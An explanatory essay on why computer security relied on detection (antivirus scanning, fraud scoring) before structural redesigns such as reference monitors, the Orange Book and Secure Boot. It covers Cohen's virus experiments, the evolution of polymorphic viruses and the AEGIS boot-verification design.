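# Why security fields relied on detection before redesigning their foundations

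## Detecting attacks and designing them out

To stop attacks, defenders of computer systems can either inspect each program, message or payment and try to recognise the bad ones, or change the system so that a whole class of attack no longer works. Antivirus scanners are an example of the first approach, and Secure Boot, a feature of most modern personal computers, is an example of the second.

An antivirus scanner searches files for code from known viruses. According to *Defenses Against Malware*, a set of Rutgers course notes, analysts at a security company run a new virus in an isolated environment, record its behaviour and pick out a sequence of bytes that seems unique to it. The company adds that sequence to a database of millions. Whenever a customer opens, saves or downloads a file, the scanner on their computer checks it for all of these sequences and blocks it if any match. The simplest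 scanners let all other files run, including those containing a virus that no analyst has seen yet.

Secure Boot controls which programs can run as a computer starts, before the operating system takes over. The computer's built-in software, its firmware, checks each program against a list of trusted items and a list of untrusted ones. *Guidance for Managing UEFI Secure Boot* (2025), a manual from the US National Security Agency, explains that a program runs only if it is on the trusted list and not on the untrusted list. Secure Boot therefore blocks a new virus that nobody has listed yet, while a scanner that checks for known viruses would miss it.

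### The main terms

*Detection* is the defence of inspecting each item or event and trying to recognise the bad ones. For example, a shop guard watches customers for signs of theft.

A *structural defence* changes the system so that a class of attack cannot work, or works only for identified parties. In the shop, locking the jewellery in a cabinet means that nobody has to judge which customers look like thieves. Ross Anderson gives a software example in *Why Information Security is Hard*. If half of the dangerous bugs in an operating system come from one kind of memory error, a new compiler (the tool that turns source code into a runnable program) might remove that half all at once, while testers would have to find the bugs one at a time. A *redesign* adds a structural defence to a system that relied on detection alone. The detection usually stays, just as a shop that buys a cabinet usually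 keeps its guard.

Many structural defences need *authentication*, which is proof of who or what something is. A passport authenticates a traveller at a border but doesn't show whether the traveller means well. Email authentication has the same limit. A criminal can register an internet domain whose name looks almost like a bank's, and Rutgers points out that mail from that domain will pass every authentication check because it really does come from there.

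Computers often authenticate software with a *digital signature*, a value that the issuer makes from the data with a secret key. Anyone who has the matching public key can check who issued the data and that nobody has changed it since. A phone makes this check before it installs an update. The *Glossary* of NIST, the US standards agency, lists authenticity and integrity among a signature's protections but excludes confidentiality, so a signature doesn't hide a file's contents. Chen, Moody and colleagues add in *Digital Signature Standard (DSS)* that a recipient can show the signature to a third party as evidence of who made it. Antivirus companies also use the word "signature" for the byte sequences in their databases, but "pattern" is a clearer word because these sequences involve no keys and prove nothing about origin.

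An *allowlist* permits only the items on it, whereas a blocklist permits everything except the items on it. NIST's definition of an allowlist ties it to a policy decision, so somebody has to settle in advance what belongs on the list. In 2015, when NIST was encouraging organisations to control which applications their staff could run, its adviser Adam Sedgewick said that antivirus software "blocks known bad activity and permits all other actions", while an allowlist permits only known good activity.

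Secure Boot uses both kinds of list and still relies on human judgement. Most computers trust Microsoft's keys by default. Microsoft requires boot programs to pass tests of quality, safety and compatibility, signs those that pass, and revokes a program if someone later finds a flaw or hidden malware in it. This means Microsoft judges the software before it ships, and judges only a few boot programs, whereas a scanner has to check every file on every machine.

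### Two kinds of error and the base rate

A detector can make two kinds of error. A *false positive* is a harmless item that it flags, as when burnt toast sets off a smoke alarm. A *false negative* is a harmful item that it misses. Many detectors score each item and flag everything above a threshold. Their designers can lower the threshold to catch more attacks, but this also produces more false positives, which disturb honest people.

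An alarm's usefulness also depends on the *base rate*, the share of all items that are harmful. Suppose customers make 10 million card payments and 0.1% of them are fraudulent. A detector catches 90% of the fraud and wrongly flags 1% of the honest payments.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fraudulent | 9,000 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
| Honest | 99,900 | 9,890,100 | 9,990,000 |
| Total | 108,900 | 9,891,100 | 10,000,000 |

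The detector raises 108,900 alarms, of which 9,000 are real. That is about 8%. Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for updating a probability on new evidence, gives the same figure directly:

P(fraud | alarm) = (0.001 × 0.9) / (0.001 × 0.9 + 0.999 × 0.01) ≈ 0.083

Honest payments outnumber fraudulent ones by 999 to 1, so a detector that flags 1% of honest payments and catches 90% of fraudulent ones produces mostly false alarms. Catching every fraudulent payment would increase the share of real alarms only to about 9%. Flagging 0.1% of honest payments instead of 1%, while still catching 90% of the fraud, would increase it to about 47%.

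The detector is still worth having. A flagged payment is about 83 times as likely to be fraudulent as a random payment, and among the payments that pass, fraud falls from one in 1,000 to about one in 9,900. Whether 8% is good enough depends on what the bank does next. A text message asking the customer to confirm the payment costs little, but automatic refusal would block eleven legitimate payments for every fraudulent one.

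The problem gets worse as attacks get rarer. *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 1999) considers software that watches a computer network for break-ins. Axelsson assumed a small site that produces a million log records a day and suffers two break-ins a day, each affecting ten records, so one record in 50,000 belongs to an attack. If the detector catches 70% of the attack records and has a false positive rate of one in 100,000, about 58% of alarms are real. If the false positive rate is one in 1,000, only about 2% of alarms are real, even if the detector catches every attack record. Axelsson expected that the person on duty would soon learn to ignore them. These frequencies are assumptions, as Axelsson acknowledged, but the result holds wherever attacks are a tiny share of events. The operator must then choose between acting on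 every alarm, which is expensive, and ignoring the alarms, which makes the detector pointless. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* also describes this choice.

### How attackers exploit a detector they can test

These calculations assume that the detector's accuracy stays fixed. Attackers try to lower it, which is easiest when they can test their attacks against the detector. Anyone can buy an antivirus product, so a virus writer can scan a new virus and alter it until the scanner no longer detects it. These changes are easy to make. Rutgers gives the example of two processor instructions that both set a value to zero but consist of different bytes. Swapping one for the other changes the virus's byte pattern but not its behaviour. Virus writers can also insert instructions that do nothing, reorder independent steps, or compress and encrypt the code. Some viruses include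 an engine that makes such changes automatically at each infection.

Suppose each altered version has an independent 10% chance of slipping past the scanner. After 20 versions, the chance that at least one gets through is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88%. The failed versions do the writer almost no harm, because nobody else sees them. The version that succeeds will pass on every computer with the same product until the company finds it and sends out a new pattern. A scanner can therefore catch 90% of the samples in a laboratory test but almost none of those a patient attacker chooses to release. Testing is harder for card thieves, because every trial payment goes through the bank's system and leaves a record.

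Repetition gives no such advantage against a digital signature. Without the secret key, a forger's millionth attempt is practically as hopeless as the first. The attacker has to bypass the signature, and NSA describes cases in which attackers did. Some manufacturers shipped computers that trusted test keys, some of which had leaked, and a program with a valid signature turned out to contain a flaw. Structural defences therefore fail too, and Anderson explains that large systems generally favour attackers because the defender has to find every flaw and an attacker needs only one. But an attacker can often get past a scanner without finding a flaw, by making a new version of the same virus.

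### The practical appeal of detection

Despite these weaknesses, detection is attractive because one party can add it without changing anyone else's system. Someone who installs a scanner gets protection the same day, whatever others do, and existing programs keep working. Scanners also fit the way people already use computers. Most operating systems let users download and run any program they like, according to *Application Whitelisting*, an NSA fact sheet that recommends allowlists as an addition to antivirus software.

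Before enforcing an allowlist, an organisation has to know every legitimate application it uses, whereas a scanner's maker can begin with a handful of known viruses and add more as they turn up. NIST advises organisations to run an allowlist in monitoring mode first, because blocking an important application missing from the list would stop people working.

Other structural defences require several parties to act. To authenticate email, the sender's organisation has to publish records or sign its messages, and the recipient's server has to check them. In *The Economics of Information Security*, Anderson and Moore explain that adoption can stall when a technology's benefit depends on how many others use it. Until enough people adopt it, the cost exceeds the benefit, so each party waits for the others to go first. They cite SSH, which encrypts remote logins, and IPsec, which encrypts traffic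 between networks, as exceptions that spread because a single organisation gained from using them internally. A scanner is even easier to adopt because it needs only one computer.

It also matters who benefits from security. An *externality* is a cost or benefit that falls on someone other than the person who decides. Anderson and Moore compare insecure computers with air pollution, because the people who connect them to the internet do not bear the full consequences. Anderson reports the economist Hal Varian's observation that users might pay $100 for antivirus software that protects their own machines, but hardly $1 for software that stops criminals from using those machines to attack Amazon or Microsoft. Externalities can therefore hold back detection as well as redesign, but detection has the advantage when it protects the person who buys it.

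### Mistake, incentives or a sensible order

Three security fields relied on detection before they redesigned their foundations. Companies sold virus scanners from the late 1980s, but Secure Boot reached ordinary computers only around 2012. Email providers filtered spam by its content before the SPF, DKIM and DMARC standards let them check which domain had sent it. Banks began scoring card payments for signs of fraud in the early 1990s, and most of them introduced chip cards and online identity checks later. Were these delays a mistake, a result of incentives, or a sensible order of work? The question is relevant today because developers of AI models now place similar filters around their systems.

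The long reliance on detection doesn't show whether it was a good choice, because poor choices can persist too. *Lock-in* is a state in which an earlier choice persists because switching is costly, even if another choice would now be better. Railways are a clear example. Puffert's *Path Dependence* traces the standard distance between rails to the horse-drawn coal tramways on which the engineer George Stephenson had worked. Most engineers have since favoured a wider track, but new lines nearly always matched neighbouring ones so that trains could run on both. David's *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY* (1985) gives a similar account of the typewriter keyboard and names three causes: parts that must fit together, savings that grow as more people use the same system, and investments (here, typists' training) that are hard to reverse. Critics replied that the rival Dvorak keyboard was at best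 a few per cent faster. Much of that dispute was about how good the alternative was, and any judgement about whether security fields were locked in to detection must also depend largely on the quality of the alternatives.

Liebowitz and Margolis, two of those critics, set a strict test for calling a delay a mistake in *Path Dependence, Lock-In, and History*. A better alternative must have been feasible, and people must have been able to know at the time that it was better. They illustrate this with the videotape formats VHS and Beta. If Beta had turned out to be better only after VHS had won, buyers might have regretted their choice, but they would not have made an error. In security, the test calls for evidence of a working structural design from the period, a record that the people in charge knew of it, and costs that they could have recovered through their own savings. Marcus Ranum comes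 close to claiming that such evidence exists in *The Six Dumbest Ideas in Computer Security*. Ranum holds that refusing everything unknown was never much harder than permitting it, and that an arms race with attackers is a symptom of the wrong choice. If so, organisations that switched early should have done better at modest cost.

If incentives caused a delay, adoption should depend on who pays for the losses, even where the technology is the same. Anderson's comparison of cash-machine fraud is evidence of this kind. When a customer disputed a withdrawal, the burden of proof fell on the bank in the United States and on the customer in Britain, Norway and the Netherlands. American banks suffered much less fraud and spent less on security. But countries differ in many other ways, so a change of rules within one country would be more convincing evidence, especially if banks or shops began to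 buy better equipment soon afterwards and no new technology explained the timing.

If it was sensible to rely on detection before redesigning, the dates and costs of the components needed for the redesign should show it. Secure Boot needs firmware that can check signatures and a body that software makers trust to issue them, and a chip card is useless in a shop without a terminal that reads it. If adoption came soon after such parts became cheap and common, and earlier adopters spent more than they saved, then waiting was reasonable and detection was useful in the meantime. If the parts had been cheap and common for years before anyone used them, the delay was due to either a mistake or bad incentives. The answer may differ among the three fields.

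## 1972 to 1987: secure operating systems came before virus scanners

The US Air Force had a plan for a secure operating system in 1972, well before companies began selling virus scanners in the late 1980s. An operating system is the software that runs a computer's other programs and controls their access to memory, files and devices. If a secure one was practical in the 1970s or 1980s, the later reliance on scanners looks more like a mistake.

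### The Air Force's problem

In the 1960s, computers began to serve many people at once through terminals. The Air Force wanted to keep Top Secret and unclassified data on the same machine, even though some of its users had no security clearance. James Anderson's *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (1972) explained why no computer on the market could do this safely. Anderson, a consultant (not the Ross Anderson quoted above), wrote it for a panel of experts from government, industry and universities.

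The panel worried most about a legitimate user who writes a hostile program. Guards and encrypted telephone lines do not stop someone who is already allowed in. Commercial computers limited which parts of memory a user's program could reach, but they lifted the limit whenever the operating system was running. A program could call the operating system to read a file, for example, and exploit a flaw in how the system handled the call. Honeywell's GCOS III operating system and its supporting software contained 200,000 to 300,000 instructions, too many for anyone to check completely.

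The Air Force therefore used separate computers for secret work or cleared every user to the highest level. The panel estimated that these workarounds cost $100 million a year.

### The case against patching

Some organisations had tried to find and fix holes one at a time. They hired "tiger teams" to attack their systems, and every team the panel knew of had broken in. Anderson added that even a failed attack would prove little, because the team might have missed a hole.

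The panel described one large system that engineers had repaired after a break-in by making more than 250 changes to the operating system. The repairs took 10 to 15 person-years, including testing, but a second attack then succeeded in less than one person-week. The panel called patching "futile" for protecting data at several levels of secrecy and estimated what each alternative would cost the defender and the attacker.

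| Approach | Cost to the defender, per system | Cost to break in |
|---|---|---|
| Leave the system as it is | None | $3,000 |
| Repair the known flaws | $500,000 | $8,000 |
| Rewrite selected parts | $1.5–2.5 million | $100,000–250,000 |
| Redesign and rebuild | $10 million | Attack blocked |

On these figures, half a million dollars of repairs made an attack only $5,000 more expensive. The first two rows drew on real attacks. The last was a prediction about a kind of system nobody had built yet, and the panel that made it was asking for money to develop one. Patching is also different from scanning for viruses, but both share a weakness because the defender deals with known problems one by one.

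### The reference monitor

The panel's alternative was a *reference monitor*, a mechanism that checks a table of permissions every time a program tries to use data, a device or another program. The table might let a clerk's program read the payroll file but not change it, and deny the program any access to a file of missile data. The monitor doesn't try to detect hostile programs, and gives them the same permissions as harmless ones run by the same user.

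Anderson set three requirements for the mechanism:

- **It must always be invoked.** If some programs can skip the check, they become part of the security mechanism and need the same scrutiny.
- **It must be tamper-proof.** Otherwise an attacker could change the permissions or switch off the check.
- **It must be small enough to verify.** People must be able to analyse and test it completely, or they cannot know that it works in every case.

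GCOS III failed this test. Its hardware check on memory was simple, but the operating system bypassed it. Treating the whole operating system as the monitor would have solved that problem but made the monitor far too large to verify. The panel proposed putting the security functions into a small *security kernel*, so that mistakes elsewhere in the operating system would not expose secret files.

Parts of this idea were older. Weissman's *Security Controls In The ADEPT 50 Time Sharing System* had already described isolating the security mechanism so that people could scrutinise it. The 1972 study also covered automated intrusion detection, but "almost as an afterthought", according to Perrine in the magazine *;login:*. So experts in this field proposed the structural defence first and treated detection as an addition.

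The Air Force began to restructure Multics, an operating system with security among its original goals, around a kernel, but the work ended in 1976 when its funding collapsed. Lipner, who had served on the 1972 panel and later managed the development of a kernel at the computer maker DEC, recalls in *The Birth and Death of the Orange Book* (2015) that some senior Air Force executives believed industry would solve any problem worth solving. An assessment in the 1970s had found serious vulnerabilities in Multics, but Karger and Schell, in *Thirty Years Later* (2002), still considered it more secure than the systems of their own day.

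### What the Orange Book demanded

The US Defense Department then tried to create a market for secure systems. It would rate commercial products and expect government agencies to buy those that rated well, instead of commissioning its own. It published its criteria, known as the Orange Book, in 1983 and revised them in 1985. The ratings ran from D, the lowest, through C1, C2, B1, B2 and B3 to A1.

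At C2, users decided who could read their files, and the system logged what they did. From B1 upwards, the system also had to label information by its secrecy and enforce two rules, known as the Bell–LaPadula model, that users could not override. Nobody could read information above their clearance, and no ordinary program could copy information into a less secret file. The second rule stopped a hostile program from leaking secrets when a cleared user ran it.

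The higher ratings called for stronger evidence that the system enforced these rules. *Mathematics, Technology, and Trust* (MacKenzie and Pottinger, 1997) explains that B2 required a formal model of the security policy, and B3 required a convincing argument that the system's specification matched that model. For A1, developers had to use approved software tools to help prove the match.

Even A1 did not require a proof that the program's code matched its specification. On one early project, trained specialists verified two to six lines of code a day. At that rate, verifying the nearly 50,000 statements in DEC's kernel would have taken 33 to 100 person-years.

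### Why few people bought these systems

By October 1990, the government had rated 20 systems. According to the National Academies' *Why the Security Market Has Not Worked Well*, one was rated A1, none B3, two B2 and the other 17 lower.

Cost was one reason computer security relied on detection before redesigning its foundations. Smith (2013) reports in *TCSEC* that the LOCK kernel took 211,000 hours of labour, more than 100 person-years. LOCK's developers never finished a full A1 evaluation, and the software was hard to move to newer hardware. Honeywell's SCOMP, the first system to receive an A1 rating, sold fewer than 30 copies in its original version and never broke even.

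Evaluation was also slow. The government completed about five a year, and a rating often arrived after newer technology had replaced the product. DEC conceived its kernel in 1981 and had a working prototype by 1984, but full field tests began only in late 1989. By then the intended hardware was slow and expensive compared with DEC's newer machines. To save time, DEC had left out support for Ethernet, the common way to connect computers in an office, and potential users complained. Lipner cancelled the project because he thought it would lose money. MacKenzie and Pottinger describe a vicious circle in which high costs and delays kept sales low, and low sales raised the cost of each copy. Export controls shrank the market further.

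The secrecy rules also got in the way of ordinary work. Lipner writes that in a US Navy experiment, an email system that followed the Bell–LaPadula model was almost unusable. Designers could exempt trusted programs from the rules, but each exemption weakened the guarantee. Banks had less use for the rules because they worried more about unauthorised changes to their records than about leaks. Even government agencies that were supposed to require rated products often chose products for their features or compatibility with existing equipment instead.

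Meanwhile, more people were using personal computers. The processor in the original IBM PC of 1981 could not keep one program out of another's memory, and any program running under MS-DOS, its usual operating system, could overwrite MS-DOS itself. No reference monitor on such a machine could be tamper-proof. An Air Force purchasing office once asked for personal computers with only a C2 rating, but had to drop the requirement because none existed. Later processors removed the hardware obstacle by adding memory protection, but they did not create demand for secure systems. IBM built a version of the Xenix operating system for the PC to the B2 standard in the mid-1980s, then handed the product to a security company instead of continuing to market it.

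Under Liebowitz and Margolis's test for calling a delay a mistake, manufacturers that stopped building secure operating systems were not making an obvious error. The people in charge knew about the design, and engineers had made it work, but manufacturers could not recover their costs. The case against the Air Force is stronger, because the panel had estimated that the main development programme would cost $8 million, about one month of the waste it estimated. Later projects showed that the $8 million figure was optimistic.

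### Cohen's experiments with viruses

The Orange Book was mainly about keeping secrets. In 1983 Fred Cohen, a graduate student at the University of Southern California, began to study a different threat. In *Computer Viruses*, Cohen (1987) defined a virus as a program that can infect other programs by changing them to include a copy of itself, possibly an altered one. A virus doesn't have to do damage under this definition. It could ask for permission and then compress files to save space.

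A virus can spread without exploiting a flaw. Suppose Alice's text editor is infected and Bob runs it. The virus now has Bob's permissions, so it can infect every program that Bob is allowed to change. Anyone who runs one of those programs spreads it further.

Cohen wrote the first experimental virus in eight hours, for a computer running the Unix operating system. He hid it in a new program that displayed Unix structures as graphics, and announced the program on the system's bulletin board. In each of five attacks, the virus gained every permission on the system in less than an hour. The average was under 30 minutes, and the fastest took under five. The virus spread even to users who knew about the experiment, and each infection took less than half a second, so nobody noticed a delay. It did no damage, and Cohen controlled each infection by hand and removed it afterwards, but the administrators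 still banned further security experiments.

In July 1984, Cohen tested a virus on a Univac 1108 whose security followed the Bell–LaPadula model. He had never used that type of machine, but the virus made its first infection after 18 hours of work. After 26 hours, he demonstrated it spreading from one user to another and from a lower security level to a higher one. The virus needed about 250 lines of code and commands.

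The virus spread without breaking the security rules. Those rules stop secrets from moving down to people without clearance, but they let a user with a high clearance run a program from a lower level, and the virus moves up with that program. Cohen concluded that none of the published designs for secure systems had a policy that could stop a virus. Structural defences did come first, but they were built to prevent leaks, so an organisation that bought a highly rated system in 1985 would still have needed a separate defence against viruses.

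A reference monitor can enforce other rules, however. Kenneth Biba's existing model reversed the Bell–LaPadula rules to protect trusted programs from less trusted information. But if a system applies both sets of rules to the same levels, no information can pass between levels.

### Three ways to prevent infection

Cohen found that a virus can spread throughout a system if users share information, recipients can pass it on, and computers can treat any information as a program. To prevent this, a system has to limit at least one of them:

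- **Sharing.** If two groups exchange nothing, a virus in one group cannot reach the other.
- **Onward flow.** A system might let Bob use Alice's file but stop him from passing it, or anything made from it, to Carol.
- **General-purpose interpretation.** If a machine can only display messages, a virus in a message never runs.

Each limit removes something useful. Complete isolation was the only policy that Cohen could prove safe, but it would prevent people from benefiting from one another's work. Limiting onward flow is less drastic, but tracking exactly which information has influenced which file takes too much computation. A practical system has to make cautious guesses, so it blocks more and more harmless sharing over time. A programmer can't work on a machine that only displays messages.

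Cohen also suggested that testing and verification might allow a program to move to a more trusted level. Microsoft later approved boot programs for Secure Boot in a similar way.

### The proof that no detector is perfect

People who want to keep sharing programs might try to detect the infected ones. Cohen (1984), in *Cure of Computer Viruses*, proved that no program can do this correctly in every case. For any detector, someone could write a program that runs the detector on itself and then does the opposite of the result, spreading only if it is classified as clean.

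1. Suppose there is a perfect detector, D. It examines any program and always answers correctly whether that program is a virus.
2. Write a program called CV that runs D and asks it about CV itself.
3. If D answers "virus", CV infects nothing. If D answers "not a virus", CV infects another program.
4. If D answered "virus", it was wrong, because CV infects nothing. If it answered "not a virus", it was also wrong, because CV infects another program.

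Both possible answers are wrong, so D cannot exist. In symbols, the program's design and the detector's accuracy require opposite things:

CV infects ⇔ D(CV) = "not a virus"

CV infects ⇔ D(CV) = "virus"

Watching what programs do, instead of examining their code, does not avoid the problem. A compiler that compiles a new version of itself is legitimate, but it meets the definition of a virus because it copies itself into another program. Whether a compiler does this depends on its input, so the detector would have to recognise the dangerous inputs, which is the same problem.

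### What the proof leaves open

Cohen concluded that a defender can detect any particular virus despite the proof, although an attacker can evade any particular detector. One of his example viruses marks each infected file with the number 1234567 on its first line. A scanner can find infected files by looking for that number until the virus writer changes it.

3OHA's *Two impossibility results in computer virology* (2024) explains a proof from 2000 by David Chess and Steve White. They described a virus that can replace part of its own code with any other program, including a copy of any detector someone builds for it. That version can then do the opposite of what the detector predicts. A detector can therefore catch every version of this virus only by also flagging some harmless programs.

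Real scanners make both kinds of error anyway. Evans, in *On the Impossibility of Virus Detection*, argues that the impossibility result rules out only a detector that is right about every possible program. A detector could still be right nearly all the time, which may be good enough for the programs people run into. Evans adds that a system can limit what a suspicious program can do, for example by redirecting the program's changes to temporary copies of files and deleting the copies afterwards. The system would then not need to decide whether the program was a virus, but useful programs would lose their changes too.

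Cohen expected defenders to settle for imperfect detection. They could look for behaviour that is rare in normal use and raise an alarm when it passes a threshold. A virus writer who knew the threshold would make the virus spread slowly enough to stay below it. Defenders could respond by varying the threshold, and the contest would continue. Cohen thought detection might still help, because a virus that has to avoid alarms spreads more slowly. The first commercial scanners, a few years later, used a simpler method and searched for known viruses.

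## 1987 to 2012: from virus scanning to Secure Boot

The first commercial scanners worked well because early viruses copied themselves exactly, so one byte pattern could identify every copy of a virus. Their main difficulty was speed. Nachenberg, an engineer at Symantec, which made Norton AntiVirus, recalls in *Computer Virus-Antivirus Coevolution* (1997) that searching whole programs for hundreds of patterns took a long time on the personal computers of the 1980s.

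Antivirus companies found two ways to avoid scanning whole files. Almost all viruses were shorter than 4 kilobytes and attached themselves to the beginning or end of a program, so a scanner could read less than 8 kilobytes of each file and still find most of them. Later scanners checked only the place where a program starts running or, if the first instruction jumped elsewhere, the code it jumped to. This normally found the virus, because a virus usually takes control as soon as the program starts.

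### Viruses that change themselves

Virus writers responded by encrypting their viruses. An encrypted virus scrambles its main code with a different key at each infection, and a short decryption routine unscrambles the code when the program runs. The routine stayed the same, so scanners searched for it instead. But it often contained only 10 to 15 distinctive bytes, and a short pattern is more likely to appear by chance in a harmless program. To reduce these false positives, some scanners tried to decrypt the suspected virus and check the decrypted code.

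A *polymorphic* virus also changes the decryption routine. It carries a "mutation engine" that writes a new routine for each infection, and some engines could produce billions of billions of billions of different routines. Symantec's *Understanding and Managing Polymorphic Viruses* dates the first widespread infections to 1991. A year later, a virus writer known as Dark Avenger gave others a ready-made engine with instructions.

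Ször and Ferrie report in *Hunting For Metamorphic* that in tests, most scanners missed some of the files infected by viruses using this engine, occasionally as many as 10%. The missed files go on infecting others. If the user keeps replacing only the files the scanner detects, every file on the computer could eventually contain a version the scanner misses.

Antivirus companies solved much of this problem with *emulation*. The scanner runs a suspect program inside a simulated computer, where it can do no damage. If the program contains a polymorphic virus, the virus decrypts itself, and the scanner can search the decrypted code for an ordinary pattern. Nachenberg explains that a virus writer might spend months on a mutation engine, while an analyst with an emulator could add detection in minutes.

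The scanner still needed a rule for how long to run each program. Running each one for five minutes would expose almost every polymorphic virus but make the scanner too slow to use. If the scanner stopped after 15 instructions, a virus could avoid detection by starting with instructions that do nothing. A perfect stopping rule is impossible, like Cohen's perfect detector, so companies used *heuristics*, or rules of thumb, to decide when to stop.

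In one example from Symantec, every program starts with a 10% probability of infection. An instruction that does nothing adds 0.5 percentage points, and overwriting a value before using it adds 1.2. A request to the DOS operating system subtracts 15, because a virus that is still decrypting itself rarely needs to make one. The scanner stops when the probability reaches zero, so a virus writer could end the examination by having the virus make one harmless request to DOS first. Changing the rules was also risky, because an adjustment that caught five new viruses might miss ten that the scanner used to catch.

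*Metamorphic* viruses went further and rewrote their whole code, so there was no constant code to decrypt. The Ghost virus of 2000 put its ten subroutines in a different order each time (10! = 3,628,800 possible arrangements), but scanners could still find patterns within the subroutines. The Zperm family inserted jumps throughout its code and replaced some instructions with equivalents, so no fixed pattern could identify it, even in memory. Analysts had to write a special program to detect it.

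By 2007 some attackers had moved the mutation engine to their own servers. *The dark side of whitelisting* (Bontchev, 2007) describes the Storm family of Trojan horses, harmful programs that pose as useful ones. The server produced a new variant for every download, about 54,000 in one week, and analysts had no copy of the engine to study.

*Behaviour monitoring* avoids some of these problems by watching what a program does on the real computer. A virus must eventually change another program to spread, however its code is disguised. But installers change programs too. Bontchev, who worked for an antivirus company, describes a monitor that reports when one program tries to write to another and leaves the user to decide whether this is an attack. Most users couldn't tell, so a scanner that named a virus and offered to remove it was much easier to use.

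### More malware and more updates

Nachenberg counted more than 10,000 viruses for DOS computers by November 1996. Symantec (2009) detected 20,547 new pieces of malware (malicious software) in 2002, 113,025 in 2005 and 1,656,227 in 2008. The 2008 figure was more than 60% of all the malware the company had ever detected. These counts exaggerate the number of new ideas because most samples were minor variants of existing malware, as Cluley points out in *AV-Test.org’s malware count exceeds 22 million*. But companies still had to deal with minor variants, because a scanner can miss them.

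In *Useful and useless statistics about viruses and anti-virus programs*, Morgenstern and Pilz (2010) compared the average antivirus product of 2005 with that of 2010. They worked at AV-Test, a German testing company, and warned that its data might not be representative.

| | 2005 | 2010 |
|---|---|---|
| New malware samples received per day | 360 | 50,000 |
| Patterns in the average product | 104,509 | 3,666,872 |
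| Updates per day | 2 | 6 |
| Usual delay before detection | 10–12 hours | 2–4 hours |
| Share of AV-Test's malware collection detected | 96.04% | 91.59% |
| False positive rate | 0.03% | 0.00157% |

The share of malware that products missed roughly doubled, from 4% to 8.4%, but companies responded faster and false positives fell by about 95%. Scanning was becoming more expensive to maintain, but it still caught most malware.

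The updates also supported a profitable business. According to Symantec's *Form 10-K* (2005), people who bought a Norton product in a shop typically received 12 months of updates, and the company sold annual renewals separately. Its consumer products, which also included some non-security software, grew from 41% of revenue in the 2003 financial year to 51% in 2005. In 2009 Symantec and its rival McAfee each agreed to pay $375,000 to settle accusations that they had renewed subscriptions without customers' knowledge (Prince, *Symantec, McAfee Reach Settlement with N.Y. AG over Probe*, 2009).

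A product that needed no updates would have given customers less reason to keep paying, but Bontchev denies that antivirus companies held back better products for this reason. Some companies had sold *integrity checkers*, which record a short value calculated from each program and warn if the program later changes. Products such as Untouchable and Integrity Master stopped virus infections very effectively, but they sold badly, and their makers closed or switched to other work. Bontchev had an interest in defending the industry, but these failures suggest that customers' preferences mattered as well as companies' incentives.

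### Ranum's case against listing bad programs

In 2005 the firewall designer Marcus Ranum attacked this approach in *The Six Dumbest Ideas in Computer Security*, calling it "enumerating badness". A typical antivirus product then recognised about 75,000 viruses, while Ranum had some 30 legitimate programs installed. It seemed absurd to him to pay $29.95 a year for an ever-growing list of bad programs when a list of 30 good ones would be enough to block everything else. He complained that operating systems offered almost no support for such a list.

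Ranum had used the same idea to protect a bank's website. The site accepted only requests that matched a complete list of correctly formed addresses, rather than trying to recognise attacks. It sent all other requests to a separate, locked-down server.

The comparison between 75,000 and 30 depends on who keeps the list. One person may need only 30 programs, but a company that sells allowlists has to cover all the programs its customers use. Bontchev reports that one such company, Bit9, had listed 2.7 billion files by 2007 and was aiming for 10 billion. Microsoft, IBM, Mozilla and the software-hosting site SourceForge together produced about 1.35 million new program files a day. That daily total was more than twice the number of new threats that Symantec detected in all of 2007.

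If users keep their own lists of allowed programs, the number of programs is manageable, but they must decide whether to add each new one. Bontchev argued that users who could reliably tell whether a new program was safe would not need antivirus software. Users keeping a list would also need a scanner to check that the computer was clean before they listed the programs already on it. In *Is Antivirus Dead?*, Bruce Schneier expected most people to dismiss warnings about unlisted programs or think that their computer was broken.

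Companies could instead ask administrators to decide which programs to allow. A defence of allowlists in Virus Bulletin's *Friendly whitelisting and other innovations* (2007) presented this local control as an advantage. Ranum thought any competent technology chief should know which programs the company used. Miessler replied that administrators often look after systems that other people chose and have little power to change them. Nachenberg, quoted in Silicon UK's *Whitelisting is good for ATMs, not so good for humans*, accepted that an administrator could list the programs on a locked-down server, but thought this was much harder for an ordinary office or home computer.

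An allowlist has gaps too. It might permit Microsoft Word but not examine the small programs, called macros, inside a Word document. The Code Red worm spread from one computer's memory to another's without creating a file to check.

Apple's iPhone showed that an allowlist can work even when users constantly install new software. Users could install new programs at any time, but only ones Apple had approved. Schneier (2011), in *Schneier-Ranum Face-Off on Whitelisting and Blacklisting*, observed that this control had not seemed to hurt sales, although it gave users less freedom. No company had this control over personal computers. Anyone could write and distribute a Windows program, and many users valued this. An allowlist was more promising for the programs that start a computer, because there are few of them and they rarely change.

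### AEGIS checks each stage of start-up

These programs also needed protection because malware that runs before the operating system can hide from it. A boot-sector virus sits in the part of a disk that the computer reads first. The Brain virus of 1986 intercepted attempts to read the infected sector and returned a clean copy, so a scanner running later on the same computer could miss the infection.

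In *A Secure and Reliable Bootstrap Architecture*, Arbaugh, Farber and Smith (1996) proposed a defence called AEGIS, which they presented at a conference in 1997. They had noticed that designers of secure operating systems assumed the hardware and start-up programs could be trusted. If an attacker has already changed the program that loads a secure kernel, the kernel cannot be trusted.

AEGIS begins with a small section of trusted code in the BIOS, the firmware of personal computers at the time. Each stage then checks the next one before handing over control:

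1. The trusted code checks the rest of the BIOS.
2. The BIOS checks the firmware on each expansion card, such as a graphics card.
3. The BIOS checks the boot block, a small program on the disk that loads the operating system.
4. The boot block checks the operating system's kernel and starts it.

For each check, AEGIS calculates a *hash*, a short value that changes if anyone alters the program, and compares it with the value in a stored digital signature. In its simplest form, the chain follows this rule:

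I₀ = true

Iᵢ₊₁ = Iᵢ and Vᵢ(Lᵢ₊₁)

Here Lᵢ₊₁ is the next layer, Vᵢ is the current layer's check on it, and I records whether a layer is intact. A layer counts as intact only if the layer below it is intact and the check succeeds. The first line is an assumption, so AEGIS cannot protect a computer if an attacker replaces the motherboard or the trusted code.

When a check fails, AEGIS repairs the damage, because continuing after a warning might run malware, and refusing to start would mean an attacker could disable the machine by damaging one file. AEGIS replaces a faulty part of the BIOS with a copy stored on an added memory card. If the boot block or kernel fails its check, the card starts a small recovery system, which fetches a verified copy from a trusted computer on the network and restarts the machine.

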